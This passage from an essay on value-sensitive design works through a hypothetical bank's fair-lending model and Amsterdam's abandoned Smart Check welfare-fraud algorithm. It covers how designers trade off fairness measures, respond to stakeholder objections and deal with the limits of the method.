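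The requirements also depend on each other. A letter that names the most important facts is of little use if the model combines 800 variables in ways nobody can summarise, so requiring understandable refusals limits which models the bank can use. Applicants who know which facts count may also try to manipulate them. The bank can partly prevent this by relying on facts that are hard to fake, such as a long record of payments.

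### When two norms conflict

The first two norms conflict. The second requires the bank to measure the gap in refusals, so the bank has to know which applicants belong to the minority. It cannot carry out this test if "no use of ethnicity" means that nobody at the bank may record ethnicity.

Van de Poel describes four ways to deal with conflicting values:

1. *Optimising* puts the values on a common scale and picks the design with the best total.
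2. *Satisficing* sets a minimum for each value and accepts a design that meets them all.
3. *Respecification* keeps the values but looks for other reasonable norms or requirements that do not conflict.
4. *Innovation* looks for a new design that avoids the conflict.

Respecification solves the bank's first problem. The norm against using ethnicity exists so that nobody gets a worse decision because of it. A test team that knows applicants' ethnicity but takes no part in decisions about them does not threaten that purpose. The bank can therefore restate the norm to say that ethnicity must not influence the decision about any applicant. The exception in the EU's AI Act allows such testing where it is strictly necessary.

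The new wording creates a privacy risk that the bank has to discuss with its stakeholders, because members of a minority may have good reasons to dislike being on a list. Friedman and colleagues recommend designing rules and organisations together with the technology. The bank can encrypt the data and log every access, but it also needs a rule against the test team sharing individual records with the lending department, and a manager who enforces it.

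The second problem is the gap itself. The bank tries four models on last year's 8,000 applicants, 6,000 from the majority and 2,000 from the minority, and sets the cut-offs so that each model refuses 1,840 people in total. The default counts are estimates, since nobody knows whether the people the bank refused last year would have repaid.

| Model | Defaults per 1,000 loans | Majority refused | Minority refused | Gap (points) |
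|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Most accurate | 30 | 20% | 32% | 12 |
| 2. Model 1 without postcode | 33 | 21% | 29% | 8 |
| 3. Model 2 plus rent payments | 31 | 22% | 26% | 4 |
| 4. Model 1 with a separate cut-off for each group | 32 | 23% | 23% | 0 |

To optimise, the bank would have to decide how much weight to give the gap. If it counts each point as half a default per 1,000 loans, model 4 has the lowest total, 32, and model 3 comes next with 33. But model 4 uses each applicant's ethnicity to decide whether to grant a loan, which is direct discrimination. If the bank instead counts each point as a tenth of a default, model 1 wins, although it has the largest gap of all. The ban on using ethnicity does not work as a limit under either weighting.

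The bank does better to treat the legal limit as a side constraint and rule out model 4 first, however good its figures. It then applies satisficing to accuracy by accepting any model with at most two more defaults per 1,000 loans than the best. That removes model 2, and of the remaining two, model 3 has the smaller gap. Model 3 is also an example of innovation, because the bank found it by collecting a new kind of evidence, records of paying rent on time. These records help applicants who have never borrowed, and in this example more of them belong to the minority.

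The bank still has to defend the remaining gap of four points. Its best argument would be that each variable predicts default within both groups and that it searched seriously for alternatives. Its weakest point is the tolerance of two extra defaults per 1,000 loans, which no law prescribes. If a fifth model had a gap of one point and 33 defaults per 1,000 loans, the bank's rule would exclude it, and a judge might well ask why three extra defaults were too many. The bank can't answer that question with the hierarchy, but the judge can use it to see that the dispute is about the tolerance and what purpose the tolerance serves.

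### The option not to build

Sometimes no design meets the requirements. The bank may have had only 40 minority borrowers, too few to tell whether any variable predicts default among them. Or every model accurate enough to be useful may leave a gap that nobody can justify.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven say that a responsible designer must then be willing to reject the AI system. They compare this with cars, aircraft and bridges, which have to meet safety standards before anyone may use them. The hierarchy also lets people trace a failed requirement upwards to the norm and the right that the system would violate.

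A project team may find it hard to reach this conclusion once it has a budget and a deadline. The method does not help, because a hierarchy starts from something that somebody has already decided to design. When a listener at van de Poel's lecture asked whether people who care about animals should design battery cages at all, he agreed that the question mattered morally but said that his approach did not cover it. The bank should therefore ask what result would make it stop before it has spent anything on the project.

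Rejecting the model does not end discrimination. If the bank goes back to its loan officers, their decisions may have a larger gap, and the reason would be harder to find. The requirements on refusals, letters and appeals make as much sense for people as for programs. A fair comparison would put last year's human decisions through the same tests as the four models. The bank might then prefer an imperfect model, or a simple published rule about income and debts.

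### Systems that change after release

A system that keeps learning may stop meeting requirements that it met at first. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) uses the term "disembody" for this loss of the values that designers built into a system. The paper gives the example of an imaginary tax office that trains a neural network to pick out returns that may be fraudulent. The designers exclude ethnicity and postcode, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. The network may still become biased through what it learns, for example by copying the habits of past inspectors. Such a bias is *emergent*, because nobody intended or foresaw it, and *opaque*, because nobody can see it by inspecting the network.

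The first of three proposed changes to the method is to add seven ready-made principles for socially beneficial AI, which serve as norms in the hierarchy. Under one principle, designers should state requirements that a test could show to be false, and release a system in small steps. Others cover explanations, consent, fairness and manipulation of the inputs.

The second change is to distinguish values that a design *promotes* from values it *respects*. A promoted value becomes a criterion that the design should meet as far as possible, while a respected value usually becomes a boundary that any acceptable design must stay within. Our bank could promote wider access to affordable loans, but it must respect non-discrimination. This distinction, which is close to Nachbar's between goals and side constraints, gives engineers a practical reason to ask which kind of requirement they are writing.

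Umbrello and van de Poel do not always keep to the distinction between a goal and a boundary. They suggest that the tax office could optimise its program for fairness as well as for catching fraud. If the office combined the two into a single score, fairness would be a goal again. To treat fairness as a boundary, the office would have to reject every version of the program that exceeded a fixed limit on unfairness.

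The third change is to continue the process for as long as the system is in use. Umbrello and van de Poel describe four phases that designers repeat: analysing the context, identifying values, formulating requirements, and testing prototypes. They discuss a German app that collected health data from volunteers during the Covid-19 pandemic. Pseudonyms and automatic deletion could protect privacy in such an app, but employers might still require their staff to use it, and designers would learn little about such effects without testing it with real people.

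A typical lender's model stays the same until the bank retrains it, but the applicants and the economy change in the meantime. If a factory that employs many minority workers closes, the gap in refusals could widen without any change to the model. Our bank therefore needs a monitoring requirement, such as a review whenever the gap rises above six points.

How often the bank should check depends partly on how much the gap varies by chance. In an average month, about 500 majority and 167 minority applicants come in. If the true gap is four points, the monthly figure will fall below zero or above eight by chance in about three months out of ten. Over a full year, the figure will usually be within about two points of the truth, but by then the bank may have unfairly refused many people. The bank can use a running twelve-month figure to spot slow changes, and test every retrained model on the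 same past applicants as the old one before releasing it. Because both versions score the same people, any difference in the gap comes from the models and not from who applied.

The bank also has to specify in advance what happens when a check fails. If the retrained model has a gap of nine points on those applicants and the old one has a gap of four, the bank can keep the old one while it investigates. If the applicants themselves have changed, an older model will not help, and the designers have to return to the earlier phases. They may find that a variable no longer predicts well, or that a norm that seemed adequate is incomplete.

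### A standard for the process

Companies can now follow a similar process set out in an engineering standard, the *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (IEEE, 2021), usually known as IEEE 7000. In an early description of the project, IEEE, an international association of engineers, listed value-sensitive design among the subjects it expected the standard to cover. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted the standard in November 2022 (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022).

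Under the IEEE standard *Systems and software engineering* (2022), an organisation consults selected stakeholders, identifies the ethical values that matter to them and ranks those values. It must then keep the values traceable from the first description of how the system will operate through to the design. In our bank, the record would link the separate test team to the norm against unjustified gaps. If a new manager wanted to close the team to save money, she could look up what it was for and which requirement the bank could no longer test without it.

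Designers rarely control budgets, so their requirements can be dropped when a project runs late. To address this, IEEE 7000 says that projects should balance limits on time and money with long-term values, and that top executives need to commit to those values. At the lenders in *The Fair Lending Model*, business managers could reject a fairer model as too expensive. Under a process like IEEE 7000's, they could probably still do so, but they would have to record the decision.

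However, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) states that it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy. A bank that follows the standard will have to ask whom its model affects, but it will not learn how large a gap is acceptable, which measure of fairness to use, or whether its test team may hold data on ethnicity. It has to get those answers from the law, its own evidence and the people it assesses. Aizenberg and van den Hoven ask whether an outside body should certify the integrity of such design processes. Such a certificate could confirm that the bank had consulted people and kept its records, but a court would still judge the refusals themselves.

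## What does the record of value-sensitive design show?

Designers have worked with value-sensitive design for about thirty years, mostly to show that it can be done. When the method was new, many people claimed that engineers could not deal with values explicitly, so finishing a project counted as a success in itself. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021), which grew out of a week-long meeting of 41 researchers, gives the example of a browser that told users about cookies. The paper says that the questions now are how to do such work well and what effects it has.

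### Twelve values from a parliamentary inquiry

In 2017 and early 2018, a UK House of Lords committee collected evidence on artificial intelligence. Umbrello (2019), in *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence Coordination by Means of a Value Sensitive Design Approach*, used this evidence to find out whether academics, campaigners, officials and companies share any values. He read 223 written submissions and the transcripts of 57 oral testimonies. He counted each value that a submission named, and when a submission proposed only a norm or a technical requirement, he traced it up the value hierarchy to the underlying value.

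He ended up with 12 values. The table shows the five with the highest totals in his counts.

| Value | Academics | Non-profits and think tanks | Government bodies | Industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 62 | 27 | 13 | 44 | 146 |
| Control | 65 | 35 | 7 | 34 | 141 |
| Security | 44 | 33 | 9 | 35 | 121 |
| Consent | 35 | 25 | 5 | 19 | 84 |
| Accountability | 35 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 80 |

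The groups share these values, but not in the same order. Non-profits mentioned control and security more often than transparency, which industry mentioned most. Umbrello's text ranks data privacy third, but his table lists only 33 submissions for it.

People can also agree on a word without realizing that they disagree about what it requires. Umbrello quotes a law professor, Chris Reed, who told the committee that transparency can mean either that someone can explain in advance how a program reaches its decisions, or that people can find out afterwards by testing it in the same circumstances. A bank with a simple scoring formula can offer the first kind, but an employer that uses a language model may only be able to offer the second.

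Non-discrimination isn't listed as a separate value. Diversity (69 submissions) and inclusivity (23) come closest, and Umbrello found both only by working upwards from requirements. An employer could train its program on data from a very diverse group of people and still let it mark women down. A count of submissions also can't establish a legal limit. Title VII would bind American employers even if nobody had mentioned discrimination to the committee.

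Umbrello acknowledges that the committee mainly heard from experts, who do not represent everyone whom AI affects, and that he did no technical investigation. He showed that a researcher can find a common vocabulary among people with different interests. It is harder to say whether they would still agree once an engineer turned "control" into a numerical requirement.

Haiyi Zhu and colleagues, in *Value Sensitive Algorithm Design* (2018), had proposed going further by using stakeholders' knowledge to design the algorithm itself and balancing their interests. They argue that a technically sound algorithm can still fail, because people may refuse to use it even when it predicts better than they do, and because it may learn old prejudices from records of past decisions. Their case study comes from Wikipedia and did not involve decisions about anyone's loan or liberty. Balancing interests would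 be risky for a lender, because it could lead the lender to treat a ban on using ethnicity as just one interest among several.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

The most detailed record of an attempt to build values into a program that assesses people comes from Amsterdam. From 2019 to 2023 the city developed Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the project as an experiment in "Responsible AI", a broad set of guidelines on fairness, transparency and accountability. The city did not formally use value-sensitive design, but it consulted people whom the model would affect, turned a value into something measurable and tested the model against it. It therefore ran into many of the problems that value-sensitive design is supposed to handle.

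Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by journalists from three organisations, describes how Amsterdam tried to build a fair AI system for welfare. The city had good reason to be careful, because a national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

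Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the initial screening, so that investigators would look into fewer people but find errors in a larger share of cases. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

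The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose workings staff could follow. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee would check each application that the model flagged, a second would investigate it and a third would make the decision.

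The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that this judgment was partly a matter of opinion, as the city admitted.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city then had to decide what a fair model would look like. These figures for the first version show how much depended on the choice:

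| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the second measure and everyone else by the other three. Amsterdam chose the third measure because officials had considered how a needless investigation affects people and wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. They rejected the second because they thought it was mainly about the model's efficiency.

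The city did turn a value into a requirement here, and it gave reasons for doing so. But the measure doesn't quite protect the people it seems to protect, because it divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the total number in the group, including those who did need investigating. In the data behind the table, about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the others did not need investigating. If the city had made the third measure exactly equal, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have been almost a third more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one (53/40 ≈ 1.3). Spreading the burden evenly between groups is a different norm from treating blameless people alike, and officials could easily have accepted the first while thinking of the second.

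### The first test and the repair

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, people without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women.

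The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. They made the opposite errors, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

The two patterns may be connected. The model learned only from the files of people already selected for investigation. If caseworkers had referred too many Dutch applicants and women, many of those files would show that their applications were in order. A model trained on them would then rate similar applicants as less suspicious than others. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it fits the bias against non-Dutch people and men.

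The team reweighted the training data to repair the model. Among past cases that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among cases that had not needed investigation. Nationality therefore influenced the training, but the model still did not use it as an input when scoring people.

This worked on the test data. Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were now about equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and in the city's internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality. Men were still at a disadvantage. Full-time parents had been more likely to be wrongly flagged even before the correction, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap grew afterwards, which the city had not checked for.

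The gap in the second measure grew too. Flags on non-Dutch applicants had already been right more often, and if the model now flagged only the clearest cases among them, those flags would be right even more often. As with COMPAS, a model generally can't satisfy every measure exactly, but improving one measure doesn't always have to make another worse. No theorem shows that helping migrants has to hurt parents, so Lighthouse Reports goes a little too far in calling such trade-offs unavoidable.

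Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in a letter that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still treat migrant women unfairly. He added that even if the city fixed that, migrant women in certain areas might still be worse off. The result for parents supports him. A city could test combinations of traits that many people share, but with only a few thousand past cases, smaller groups would soon have too few people to compare.

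### The pilot

The city tried the repaired model on live applications in 2023. A city website, openresearch.amsterdam, dates the pilot from April to August, though other accounts give shorter periods. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications and failed on all three of the city's aims. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, it was only about as good as caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and it was biased again. This time women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

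The excess of investigations has a fairly simple explanation. More than half the cases in the training data had needed investigation, because caseworkers had already picked them out as suspicious. Among applicants in general, caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent. Suppose that 7 per cent was also the share who really needed investigating, and that half of the training cases did. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56, which corresponds to odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data. Among ordinary applicants the same evidence would give odds of

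1.27 × 7/93 ≈ 0.096 to 1,

or a chance of about 9 per cent. The city could have dealt with this by raising the threshold.

It is less clear why the bias changed direction. The team had tuned the weights on past cases, and the 2023 applicants may have differed from the people in those cases. Chance could also have contributed. In an invented example that fits the 22 per cent, the model wrongly flags 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. A gap at least that large would appear about 15 per cent of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike.

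Sources disagree about how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the first human check, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If so, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier work on other people.

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year to improve the model, but he accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. The model's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use but still includes the claim that the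 model can judge applications better than a staff member.

One can read this as a success. Amsterdam set out what it wanted from the model, tested for it, published much of what it found and stopped when the results were bad. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often. Amsterdam's openness also allowed outsiders to discover the problem with parents. Transparency, the value that came first in Umbrello's count, exposed the unfairness but didn't remove it, which is as much as one could reasonably expect from transparency.

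But the city went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions it had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". By the time the journalists published their account in June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff. The caseworkers might not pass the tests that Smart Check failed.

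### The people who said no

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others, advised the city on benefits. Officials first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021, about two years after design work began. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age. The council's members remained opposed, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

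This objection would apply even to a model that spread its mistakes evenly across groups, because such a model would still have scored every applicant to find a few. The council was asking whether that burden was justified at all. The city kept trying to make the burdens equal, but more bias tests could not have answered the council's question.

De Koning doubts that the whole council would ever have supported the idea. He says that there was "too much emotion" in the group and that its members feared another scandal. He may be right that better meetings would not have persuaded them. But one of their stated objections was to a discriminatory computer system, and the pilot gave that objection some support. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, also told the journalists that the council had always said the caseworkers' existing process discriminated.

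Their opposition does not seem peculiar to Amsterdam. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports a study of what benefit recipients think about AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection. The study sensibly recommends involving vulnerable groups in the design, but Amsterdam did that to some extent and the people it consulted said no, so designers who consult people have to be prepared for that answer.

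The city carried on with the pilot. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. In December 2023, a few weeks after the project ended, the city's executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), the decision that repealed its founding rules. The timing alone doesn't show that the two were connected. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* now presents Smart Check as an example of participation and calls the Participation Council's input "valuable", without mentioning that the council had asked the city to stop.

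### Can the method rank values without a moral theory?

Philosophers had criticised value-sensitive design on related points well before the pilot. In 2011 Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that the method has no ethical theory of its own and so no principled way to settle conflicts between values. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren later added that without such a theory designers can't tell real moral values from what stakeholders merely want. They recommended that designers commit to a mid-level theory, more specific than a system such as utilitarianism but general enough to guide different projects.

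Defenders of value-sensitive design can reply that its openness about moral theory is useful. A utilitarian and a believer in natural rights can work on the same lending model as long as they agree that it must not use ethnicity. The accounts of wrongful discrimination discussed earlier would lead a regulator to different rules, so a team that had to choose one first might never begin the design. Designers can also take their fixed commitments from another source, as Aizenberg and van den Hoven do from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

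That reply works for limits that nearly everyone accepts or that the law imposes regardless. It is much weaker for a choice like Amsterdam's between four measures of fairness, which the Charter does not clearly settle. The city's own *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) offers a decision tree to help developers pick a measure, and calls structural bias "a social issue first and a technical issue second". With a theory, officials would at least have had to say whether they cared about groups or about blameless individuals. IJmker thought that questions such as what bias is, and when profiling is justified, belonged to ethics and politics and could not be put "into a checkbox". A city council vote would not have made the choice morally right, but residents could have voted out the councillors who made it.

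A related complaint is that the method assumes universal values. Umbrello treats the values at the top of the hierarchy as independent of culture, though he acknowledges that this is disputed and that his own material comes from one country. He answers that the norms below them can vary. Anti-discrimination law fits this picture quite well. American and European lawmakers both value equal treatment of the sexes, yet most American states let insurers pay women smaller annuities and the EU does not. But an insurer that sells annuities needs to know the norm, and nobody could work it out from the shared value.

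### Who speaks, and who decides?

The value of consulting stakeholders depends on which stakeholders are chosen. Umbrello's experts were a poor sample of the public. He suggests that later studies include other groups, and that designers themselves consider values that stakeholders overlook. The second suggestion is necessary because people can't object to effects they know nothing about, but it also lets designers fill the gaps with their own opinions, which consultation was supposed to prevent.

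Amsterdam did better on this point. Its council included people who lived on benefits, though 15 members could hardly represent all of the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, let alone people who had not yet applied. A larger or more representative panel might have found more problems with the model, but it would have had no more power than the council to stop it.

The method's founders largely agree with their critics about power. Friedman and colleagues accept that, with a few exceptions, projects so far "have not directly addressed the issue of power". Many teams assumed that an organisation's policies or the law would support doing the right thing. Friedman and colleagues call for ways to identify who holds power during a project and how the finished design changes that, but they do not specify what these would be.

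A modest improvement would be to tell stakeholders, before consulting them, which decisions they can make. Amsterdam's participation rules already require officials to be clear from the start about the scope of participation and what they will do with the input. If the city had applied these rules strictly to Smart Check, it would have had to tell the Participation Council in 2021 whether it would accept "no" as an answer. If not, members could have decided whether six months of meetings were worth their time.

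### Does it lead to better systems?

None of the projects described so far shows that value-sensitive design produces fairer or more lawful systems than ordinary design. Researchers in the field have worried about the technical part of the method, which would supply much of the evidence. The title of Anne Gerdes and Tove Faber Frandsen's 2023 systematic review of the field asks what happened to the technical investigations.

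Friedman and colleagues suggest several ways to test value-sensitive design. Researchers could collect failed projects as well as successful ones, since design researchers usually publish only their successes. They could also check whether stakeholders find the results more acceptable than those of a standard process, or apply the method where standard design has already failed. Friedman and colleagues also warn that a failure is hard to interpret, because the fault may lie with the method, an unskilled designer or a badly framed project.

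Smart Check shows how hard that is. The city started with a solution, consulted recipients late and went ahead although they had asked it to stop. A defender of value-sensitive design could therefore say that the project's failure is no evidence against the method. But if every failure counts as a misuse of the method and every finished project as a success, no result could count against it. To avoid this, designers would have to write down beforehand what following the method properly means and which outcomes would count against it.

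A public agency could test value-sensitive design directly by giving a dozen teams the same records, task, budget and legal advice, and asking half of them to use the method while the others follow their usual practice. Independent testers would then compare accuracy, gaps between groups and the number of unlawful features, and ask people who might be scored which systems they would accept. The results would also need to account for teams that refused to build anything, because otherwise the test would penalize refusal, which was the answer Amsterdam's council gave. Such a trial would be expensive, and with a dozen teams it could detect only large differences.

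Even ordinary evaluations of working systems remain scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's system based on five years of real decisions, notes that evidence of how public-sector AI behaves inside the organisations that use it is still limited. To learn whether a values-led design made a difference, researchers first need such evidence for both the new system and the caseworkers it is meant to replace.
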